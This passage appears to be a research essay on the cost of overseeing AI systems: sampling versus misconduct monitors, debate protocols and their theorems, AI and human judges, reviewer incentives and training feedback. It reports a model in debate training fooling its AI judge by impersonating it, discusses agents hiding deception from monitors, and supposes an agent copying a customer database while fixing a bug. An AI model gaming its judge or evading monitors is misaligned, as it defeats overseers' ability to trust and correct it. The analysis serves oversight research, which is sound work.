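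Many of those tokens may have been wasted. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed at the rewriting stage, before any judge evaluated them.

All three studies used fairly small open models, so they don't settle the question for frontier models. The solver also isn't necessarily the best checker. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that, in a video reasoning test, a strong checker did better answering the questions itself than choosing among another model's answers.

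Voting also requires answers that a program can count. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models compare solutions in pairs. On hard programming problems, a single attempt by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was right 40.2% of the time. Using 48 comparisons to choose among 16 attempts raised that to 63.9% but added 300% to the number of model calls. On real software bugs, using the same method to choose among eight fixes by Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 33.3%, compared with 26.3% for taking the first fix. To benefit from repeated attempts at such tasks, a developer has to pay for some kind of check, whether a model's comparison or a set of tests.

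### Why solving again can't replace a check for misconduct

These studies measure how often the final answer is right. Solving the problem again competes with checking the answer because both can raise that rate. But an agent can fix a bug correctly and copy a customer database while doing so, and counting final answers won't reveal the copying, no matter how many times the agent fixes the bug.

Running an agent again can increase the risk of harm. Suppose it does something harmful in one run out of ten. If a developer runs it nine times and then votes on the results, there is a 61% chance that at least one run has already done harm.

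Voting is safer if the agent proposes actions and waits for the vote before taking any. With nine independent runs, the chance that most of them propose the same harmful step is then about 0.1%. But if the model is biased toward that step and proposes it in 60% of runs, the vote selects it 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that repeated attempts can likewise reinforce reasoning errors when a model has a systematic bias.

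The high ratios in this research probably overstate how much compute a check for misconduct needs. Checking a hard solution can take as much reasoning as writing it, whereas a monitor may only need to detect a plan that the agent has stated openly. Even when checking for correctness, OpenAI's code reviewer found a large share of serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. But Montgomery and colleagues' low-compute scorer would be a poor template for a misconduct monitor, because they removed the solver's reasoning before the scorer was given the solution.

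Solving and monitoring still draw on the same compute budget. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, giving the solver 19% more tokens raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. A firm that could afford only one 19% increase would have to give up that gain to run a misconduct monitor with the same overhead, and its customers would notice the lower accuracy much sooner than the monitor.

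## Debate between models before a judge

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or a cheaper model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, the debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, models trained on this game should learn to argue for true answers.

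The judge doesn't have to follow the whole task, because the debaters narrow the disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One model defends the change and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges they disagree only about which version of a library is running in production, and a person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

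Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits and a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels it saw.

### What a debate costs at equal prices

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens to produce an answer. Two debaters then take four turns each, at 500 tokens a turn, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens. If the price per output token is the same for all the models, the debate and the judge's output add 50% to the output cost of the answer.

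Reading costs much more. Before each of the eight turns, a debater rereads the answer and everything both sides have said so far, and the judge reads it all at the end:

8 × 10,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 7) + 14,000 = 108,000 input tokens

Reading tokens at a fifth of the output price adds another 216%, so the debate costs about 266% as much as writing the answer. Most of this comes from reading the answer nine times at 20% each, which adds 180% regardless of the answer's length.

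In the best case, with all the input coming from the cache at a tenth of its normal price, the total would drop to about 72%. If the judge is a different model whose input is billed at full price, the total is about 97%.

The table compares the full debate with two simpler checks, in which the judge reads the answer alone or with a single 500-token critique.

| Check | Writing | Reading | Total | Total with all input cached |
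|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| One critique, then the judge | 15% | 41% | 56% | 19% |
| Full debate | 50% | 216% | 266% | 72% |

If token prices fall together, these figures don't change. A cheaper judge would lower the total only a little, because the debaters are copies of the strong model and account for 228 of the 266 points.

The real ratio could be higher or lower. If each debater reasoned privately for 2,000 tokens before every turn, that would add another 160%. If 9,000 of the original 10,000 tokens were private reasoning that the debaters and the judge didn't read, the total without caching would fall from 266% to about 104%. But they would then miss the evidence in that reasoning, which is often where an agent reveals that it is cheating.

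With a human judge, most of the cost of a debate is the judge's time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the answer costs 40 cents and the debaters' tokens cost about 91 cents. Ten minutes of a judge who costs $100 an hour comes to $16.67, or 95% of the cost of the debate. The debate costs about 44 times as much as the answer, and if tokens became ten times cheaper, that ratio would rise to about 420. The debaters' tokens would cost as much as the judge's ten minutes only if the answer cost about $7.30.

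### What the efficiency theorems bound

Several theoretical papers analyse how the work required for debate grows with the size of the task. They treat the task as a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement, and express the amount of work in the form O(T), which means at most some constant times T once T is large.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) aimed to limit the work required of both the honest debater and the judge. In their simplest protocol, one model writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that, for a task that takes T steps, the honest debater can win in O(T log T) steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is constant. In their example of a legal contract, a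 person would check a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The work can be written out as an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end.
- The debaters can predict how people would judge each step.
- The debaters and the judge can question independent copies of each model, which have to give consistent answers.
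- If human judgements vary, small shifts in them have only a limited effect on the final result. The number K measures how large that effect can be, and the human judgements needed grow with K².

These bounds describe how the debaters' work grows with the length of the task, so they are compatible with almost any overhead ratio. A debater that does 1% as much work as the task and one that does 1,000 times as much are both within O(T). With the log T factor and an omitted constant of 1, the honest debater alone could take up to about 20 million steps on a task of a million steps, an overhead of 2,000%.

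The constant number of human judgements can also be very large. In the protocol for variable human judgement, the judge must collect 192 × d² × log 100 samples when a debater challenges a step, where d is 150 × K rounded up. With K = 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million human judgements on one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make a proof work. A practical version would surely use far fewer judgements, but the theorem doesn't show how many it would need.

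Theorists have since reduced the amount the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates that is 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds one more. The judge can read so little because one debater first writes down the value of every gate, and the amount of writing grows in proportion to the task.

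The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate deals with a way of cheating called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know one of these claims is false, but finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible. The honest debater loses because it can't point to the error.

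In the new protocol, one model, the prover, splits its claim into q smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the two models repeat the process on the corresponding claim for d rounds, until a person judges one small question. If neither model can find the flaw, the prover can't show that any probability is wrong, so it gains almost nothing.

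Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. An honest prover can win if some model of its kind can answer all the smaller questions and if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't overturn the conclusion. An honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low score even when the argument is unstable. The protocol will therefore reject some correct arguments, because it can't tell an unstable true argument from an unstable false one. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.)

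The number of model queries in one such debate is

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ ÷ η²)

where n is the length of the question and η is the error the developer will tolerate in the scores. The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but the bound allows a very large multiple. Going from two smaller claims per round to four raises q × 2^(3q) from 128 to 16,384, which outweighs the saving from needing fewer rounds. Halving η quadruples the cost.

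The second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They give protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge, provided that a small fraction of wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result. If the result would be the same with 1% of the judgements wrong, the judge would need to check on the order of 100 of them, even if the task involved 10,000. The protocols require the model to run in polynomial time, which again allows almost any overhead.

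### A full debate or a single critique

The extra tokens used in debate may not improve the judge's decisions. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy, in which a model argues for its answer without an opponent, in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either method.

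Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported clearer benefits with a different design. One model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge on competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three pairs and made no detectable difference on the other two. Scores are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

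Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one critic-judge pair that gained nothing from debate, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that were reviewed when it worked without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. A developer using that pair would have paid for a critic that reduced the judge's own checking.

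For one of the successful pairs, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters. The table gives the scores on 976 programming problems.

| What the judge saw | Weaker judge (Qwen3.5-35B) | Stronger judge (Qwen3.5-122B) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
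| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

A single critique did as well as a full debate. In the worked example, the critique costs 56% as much as the answer, and the full debate costs 266% as much. On this evidence, money spent on the rebuttals is mostly wasted when a developer only wants a verdict.

The stronger judge reduced debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3, so a developer could spend money on a better judge instead of a critic. If the weaker judge's tokens cost a fifth as much as the stronger judge's, the token counts from the worked example put a critique plus the weaker judge at 31% of the cost of the answer, and the stronger judge alone at 30%. The critique is the better buy at those prices because it scores 0.846 with the weaker judge, against 0.801 for the stronger judge alone. The actual token counts may have been quite different, especially if the critic reasoned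 at length.

A simpler change, which added no cost, was to remove the instructions that told the weaker judge to be sceptical. The judge's score on the answer alone then rose from 0.661 to 0.746, and debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score. If the critic can be trusted, a developer could use its verdict without a judge. The reason to add a judge is that the critic is as capable as the model it criticises and might be untrustworthy in the same way, a possibility these experiments didn't test.

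### Comparisons at equal compute

To give consultancy extra tokens too, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that independently produced and defended its own answer. On the pair in the table, this raised the score by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, while debate raised it by 14. On a weaker pair, where debate hadn't helped, the second consultant lowered the score by nearly 6 points. They made this comparison only on programming problems and call it preliminary.

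The research group Arcadia Alignment gave the extra tokens to the model that answers the question. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and small open models as judges, on 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, it generated 50 answers and selected those the judge scored highest. On the programming questions, selecting more strictly by the judge's score alone made the answers less accurate, because the judge gave persuasive mistakes higher scores. Adding a critic prevented this loss of accuracy.

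In the control, the answering model could think for as many extra tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. The control matched the tokens written but apparently not the tokens read. Reading accounts for about four fifths of the cost of a debate in the worked example, so the answering model should probably have been given more extra tokens to match that cost.

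Arcadia Alignment also tried selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of an answer. This made no clear difference compared with an ordinary critique, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

For each question, the experiment made about 52,500 calls to the debaters, which cost roughly $500, while the judge cost only about $3. As with other research prototypes, a lower absolute price would help directly by making it affordable to test more questions, since 28 are too few to settle much.

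### Debate during training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly for training, where its cost is more affordable because it is spread over all the tasks the model later does. If debate added $5 million to a training run and the model then did a billion tasks at 10 cents each, the extra cost would be half a cent per task, or 5%. Over a hundred billion tasks, it would be 0.05%.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training with an AI judge, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text in which it impersonated the judge or a critic.

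When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Debate took more training steps than the ordinary method to reach its best result, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter. Using separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues don't give a total cost or compare the methods at equal compute. But training the ordinary method for longer wouldn't have closed the gap, since its accuracy fell as training continued.

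The method also needed a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than ordinary training. This is hard to reconcile with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is enough, unless the difference appears only over a long training run.

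### Whether a model can replace the human judge

Debate is far cheaper with a model as the judge, so it matters whether models judge debates as well as people do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Model judges were 76% and 54% accurate. The human study took over a thousand hours of paid judging.

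Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no private text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and 507 people each made one decision. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. When models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

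These results don't strongly support paying people to judge. Each claim had two options, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and GPT-5.2 was far more accurate before reading any debate than people were afterwards. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is partly unfair to debate, which is meant to help with questions the judge can't answer alone. Carro and colleagues got people to 65.3% by combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, but this multiplies the largest cost. A panel of three to seven people at ten minutes each would cost $50 to $117 per answer.

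### Why developers don't use it routinely

No developer appears to have said that it routinely uses debate before a judge to check its models' work, but several have studied the method. Irving and colleagues worked on it at OpenAI in 2018, and Google DeepMind has worked on the theory and on training experiments. Anthropic (2023) described experiments in which it trained a judge and debaters together. The judge evaluated one continuous debate and did not have to focus on a single disputed point. Anthropic expected this format to make some questions "extremely expensive to resolve".

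Automated code review by several agents is the closest thing to debate in everyday use, but it resembles the single critique more because no agent defends the code.

The extra compute is part of the explanation. On a fixed compute budget, a lab that debated every answer at an overhead of 266% could produce only 27% as many answers as it could without debate, or 58% as many at an overhead of 72%. OpenAI's internal monitoring has an overhead of about 20%.

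But debate's unproven benefit probably explains more than its cost does. Some customers pay for code reviews that cost more than the code, so a high cost ratio doesn't rule out a check that people think works. Debate has worked with some pairs of models and failed with others, and most of the positive results come from mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can already check the answer. Kenton and colleagues list the extra compute among debate's limitations, but the open question they call most critical is whether its benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

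A developer convinced of the benefit could also avoid most of the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap monitor chooses which answers go to a full debate. If the monitor sent 5% of answers, the debates would add about 13% to the cost of all answers, even without caching. A human judge would still be expensive. If a person spent ten minutes on each debated answer, their time would cost an average of 83 cents across all answers, about twice the 40 cents it costs to write one.

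## Human review when the task gets cheaper and the reviewer does not

An hour of a person's time costs about the same whether tokens are cheap or expensive. Each cut in token prices therefore makes human review more expensive relative to the task, and a firm that wants to hold the overhead ratio steady has to review a smaller share of its tasks:

share of tasks people can check = ceiling on the ratio × task cost ÷ price of a review

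The table assumes a 10% ceiling and a price of $25 per review, GitLab's figure for 15 minutes of a senior engineer's time. The last column shows how many times a recurring fault must occur before there is a 95% chance that a reviewer has seen it.

| Task cost | Share people can check | Reviews per 10,000 tasks | Occurrences before a reviewer probably sees the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40% | 4,000 | 6 |
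| $10 | 4% | 400 | 74 |
| $1 | 0.4% | 40 | 748 |
| $0.10 | 0.04% | 4 | 7,488 |

If a tenfold price cut leads the firm to run ten times as many tasks with the same number of reviewers, the reviewers find the fault after about as many days as before, but by then it has affected ten times as many tasks. The chance that a reviewer checks a disastrous action that happens only once falls from 1 in 25 to 1 in 250.

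Redwood Research puts the cost of AI at roughly 3% of the human cost for tasks of the length that a frontier model completes half the time. At $100 an hour, an eight-hour task of this kind costs $800 when a person does it and $24 with AI. A 15-minute human review at the same rate adds $25, which more than doubles the cost of using AI. To keep the review under 10% of the AI cost, the reviewer would have to finish in 86 seconds. The model also fails about half of these tasks, so a firm without an automatic test can hardly skip the review.

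### A model of the cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this divergence. In its full form, the cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = H_i ÷ (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i measures how complex the task is, K_C is the stock of computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is a firm's private data. More compute or more knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost for a person to verify the result is

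c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) ÷ S

where w is the verifier's wage, t_fb is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was good, and S is the verifier's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. Compute doesn't appear in this formula.

A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it if c_H is below a budget B. The two conditions divide all tasks into four zones:

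| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify:

Δm = m_A − m_H

The main predictions use a simplified cost of automation, i ÷ K_C, with difficulty i spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share of tasks AI can do cheaply, m_A, then equals w × K_C until it reaches 100%. As compute grows without limit, AI can do every task cheaply, and the gap becomes the share of tasks that people can't afford to verify.

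The gap can hide a problem. Suppose people can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and compute then doubles.

| Share of all tasks | Before | After compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do cheaply | 40% | 80% |
| People can afford to verify | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |
| AI can do cheaply, but people can't afford to verify | 20% | 40% |
| Measurability gap | −10 points | 30 points |

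The gap is negative at the start, although a fifth of all tasks are already in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this zone drives the risk, and they use the gap as a rough gauge of it.

The model indicates only the direction of change. The wage, the verification budget and the growth of compute are assumptions, and none of the model's quantities are estimated from data. The measurements cited with it come from other research. According to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, they include a rise in scores from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year on a benchmark of software bugs, and a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. Both figures are consistent with the model, but neither measures the cost of verification.

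The budget B matters most for the claim that affordability depends on the overhead ratio. Catalini and colleagues describe it as the most a firm will pay for safety, or the economic value of the task, and they hold it fixed while compute grows. In their model, then, cheaper compute doesn't directly make any given task less affordable to verify. It adds automated tasks, some of which people can't afford to check. If a firm instead set its budget at a fixed fraction r of the task cost, it could afford a review only when

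w × t_fb ÷ S < r × i ÷ K_C

A tenfold increase in compute would then require reviews to become ten times cheaper, as in the sampling calculation. Whether human review shrinks that quickly depends on how firms set the budget, which the model does not specify.

The formula for verification also counts waiting time as work. Someone who approves an investment may have to wait five years to learn whether it was wise, but nobody pays them a full wage to wait. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating the delay as a period when the verifier is liable for an undiscovered error. That is reasonable for an insurer, but it makes c_H a poor guide to what a firm would pay its reviewers.

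Experience lowers the cost of verification only if a reviewer's speed rises faster than their wages. If a reviewer who earns $100 an hour needs 15 minutes, the review costs $25. An expert who is twice as fast but earns $250 an hour would cost $31.25 for the same review.

Experience may also become scarcer. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain it by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and lose it at a rate d. If T_m is the time spent on routine work and T_sim the time spent practising, experience settles at

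S = (T_m + T_sim) ÷ d

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and AI takes over three quarters of the routine work. Experience falls by 60%, so at an unchanged wage a $25 review would eventually cost $62.50. The fall in junior employment is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence of whether today's juniors will be worse reviewers in ten years.

Firms can avoid the reviewer's wage by having AI do the checking, and in Catalini and colleagues' model the cost of AI checking falls with compute. They warn that an AI checker will share the blind spots of the AI it checks, and they represent this with a penalty that they assume is much greater than 1 but don't measure. Shared blind spots are a real concern, but people aren't always the better checkers. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers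 did.

### Paying reviewers to stay attentive

The sampling calculation assumes that a reviewer who looks at a faulty task notices the fault. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that this attention costs more as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they reason that a firm has to pay reviewers much more to keep looking for errors when the output is almost always correct.

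Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. The worker chooses how much effort e to spend on checking, and catches an error with probability q(e). The firm can't see the effort, only whether the final output is right:

probability that the output is right = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose a careful check takes effort the worker values at $5 and always catches an error, and the firm pays a reward for every correct output. If the AI's output is wrong with probability p, checking raises the worker's chance of the reward by only p, so it is worthwhile for the worker only if p times the reward exceeds $5.

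| AI's error rate | Reward needed per correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $500 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 |

The firm has to pay this reward on nearly every task, because nearly every output is correct. At an error rate of 1%, a worker who checks nothing still collects it 99% of the time.

For rewards like this one, Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes might cost less, but under any scheme that depends only on accuracy, the payment grows without limit as errors become rarer.

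These results assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that the firm can't observe them or fine them for a missed error. A manager who can see whether a reviewer opened the relevant files has cheaper options. The results therefore don't mean that a real reviewer will demand $5,000 per task, but they do explain why a firm that pays ordinary wages may get less attention than it expects. Knowledge at Wharton lists three possible responses: limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

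There is experimental evidence for the behaviour, but not for the size of the payments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI gave them a confident prediction. The same people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. A reviewer can therefore be both inattentive and overconfident.

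AI reviewers may also check less when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Its instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check paid off only if the error rate was above

27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes = 4.5%

When the researchers told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it made either all nine lookups or none, and it switched from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. One lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them.

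The AI reviewer roughly followed the time values in its instructions, so its behaviour wasn't necessarily a failure. At an error rate of 1%, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an average of 6 minutes. A firm with perfectly conscientious human reviewers would have the same reason to stop checking every line, unless a missed error wasted more than 45 hours.

Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors for reviewers to find. If a firm plants an error in 5% of tasks and pays $100 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer an average of $5 a task. That is enough to pay for the reviewer's effort whether the AI makes an error once in ten tasks or once in 10,000. Planting errors removes the extra cost of motivating people to look for rare errors, but the firm must still pay for their time, and $5 is five times the cost of a $1 task.

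In tests, the method, which also chooses which items people should label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% on election-survey data and 70% on protein data. The data were real, but the workers were simulated and behaved as the model assumes. Real reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, or become good at finding those while still missing the AI's own.

### The time and expertise a review takes

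Even an attentive reviewer may need far more than 15 minutes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Its final figures were within the permitted margin of error, so a reviewer who checked only the answer would have passed it. When the scientists checked the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

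A reviewer needed access to the agent's steps to find this error, and needed to know the laboratory's method to recognise it. Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must know its limits, see clearly what it did, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. They also recommend measures that a price of $25 for 15 minutes of someone's time does not include: giving reviewers dedicated time, training and staff, and deciding in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access or order a rerun.

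Reading the record of an agent's work can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, which would cost $50 at $100 an hour. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the same messages for about 4 cents.

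Some checks are much quicker. For a task on how flies walk, the lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so something is wrong if one line doesn't rise as the other falls. But the graph can look normal even when every label is off by one video frame, which is an easy mistake to make because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

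Reviewers can also do some of the work in advance by writing more detailed instructions. In one small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but the detailed prompt used more tokens, and someone has to spend time writing it.

Passi and Singh studied people evaluating agents but don't report hours or costs. Their cases show what a thorough review involves, but not how often a quick one would be enough.

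Many organisations seem to be reviewing less. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software company JumpCloud, in which the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share allowing AI to take such actions with no human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling access to company systems, so it has an interest in raising the alarm. The figures also don't show whether cost was the reason for the change.

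### Human feedback in training

Developers also pay people to write examples, rate answers and supply correct solutions for training. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenues of the major data-labelling companies with the compute cost of training six leading models released that year. They estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much.

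The comparison counts only the compute for each model's final training run, not for the experiments that came before. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. If the same tenfold ratio held for all six developers, labelling would have cost about 30% as much as all research and development compute.

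Zhipu, a Chinese developer, appears to spend an even smaller share on labelling. According to Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, Zhipu's prospectus indicates that compute takes about 70% of research and development spending and data annotation takes 6% to 7%, roughly a tenth as much. Nuefunnel suggests that Zhipu may use a lot of AI-generated data, pay low wages for annotation, or both.

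Zhu and Kang's two case studies show why a developer would want to replace human labels. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in compute to train on around 140,000 examples. If people had labelled them at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. The $14 million is hypothetical, since the examples may have come from another model. If Claude Opus 5.5 read 5,000 tokens and wrote 2,000 for each example, the whole set would cost about $8,400.

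No developer appears to have published what share of its feedback AI now writes. AI has taken over some jobs almost completely. AI models wrote most of the training conversations for Anthropic's misuse classifiers, and an AI judge supplied the rewards in Google DeepMind's debate experiment. But developers still buy a lot of human data. willdepue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that spending on outside vendors is roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to grow more than tenfold by 2030.

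Much of this money goes toward teaching models new skills, so the total overstates what developers spend on human oversight. As with debate during training, the developer spreads the cost over every task the model does, so $1 billion of feedback adds one cent per task over 100 billion tasks. The sampling problem applies to people who check a model's work after release.

### Ways to make human review go further

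A firm can use risk to decide which tasks its staff review. Suppose it runs 10,000 tasks at $1 each, ten of which are harmful, and spends 10% of the task cost, or $1,000, on oversight. If that pays for human review of 40 tasks picked at random, the firm has about a 4% chance of reviewing even one harmful task. If it instead spends $100 on an AI monitor and $900 on human review of the 36 most suspicious tasks, and those include half of the harmful ones, its reviewers see five.

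This works only if the monitor raises few false alarms. To leave room for those five, no more than 31 of the 9,990 harmless tasks can rank as high as they do, a false positive rate of about 0.3%. The firm also needs to check some tasks at random, or nobody will see what the monitor misses.

Of the possible remedies, risk-based review has the best evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Under that policy, also showing people the AI's prediction added negligible benefit. The result applies when the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy. An agent hiding something could appear confident, so a firm worried about deception would need a separate monitor to choose which cases people review.

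AI can also prepare the evidence for reviewers, for example by linking each part of a result to the steps that produced it, as Passi and Singh recommend. If this cut a review from 15 minutes to three, its price would fall to $5 and people could check 2% of $1 tasks instead of 0.4%. A fivefold fall in the cost of the task would cancel that gain. If task costs fell 13-fold a year, the fastest of the estimates for a fixed level of performance, this would take about seven and a half months.

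The evidence that such help improves review is mixed. In one experiment, debate made people more accurate, but still not much better than guessing. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did no better on average with an AI tool than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. They gave the AI too little weight and overlooked that it often used the same information they did. The radiologists received a prediction rather than an organised set of evidence, so the study is more a warning about AI assistance in general than a test of this proposal.

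Some tasks are valuable enough that human review remains a small share of their cost or value. For a $25 review to stay within 10% of the task cost, the AI has to use at least $250 of tokens. If the AI costs 3% as much as a person, the same job would cost about $8,300 to have a person do, or 83 hours of work at $100 an hour. Few people could check two weeks of work in the 15 minutes that $25 buys. Redwood Research found that the 3% hasn't risen as tasks get longer, so larger tasks reduce review's share of the cost only if review time grows more slowly than the task does.

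As with automated code review, many firms will instead compare the cost with that of the human labour it replaces. A job that takes a person four hours costs $400 by hand, or $12 with AI at the same 3%. Adding a $25 review roughly triples the AI cost to $37, which is still 91% less than the $400. A firm can therefore review every job, as long as it has enough qualified reviewers and doesn't have to match a competitor that skips review and bases its price on the $12 alone.
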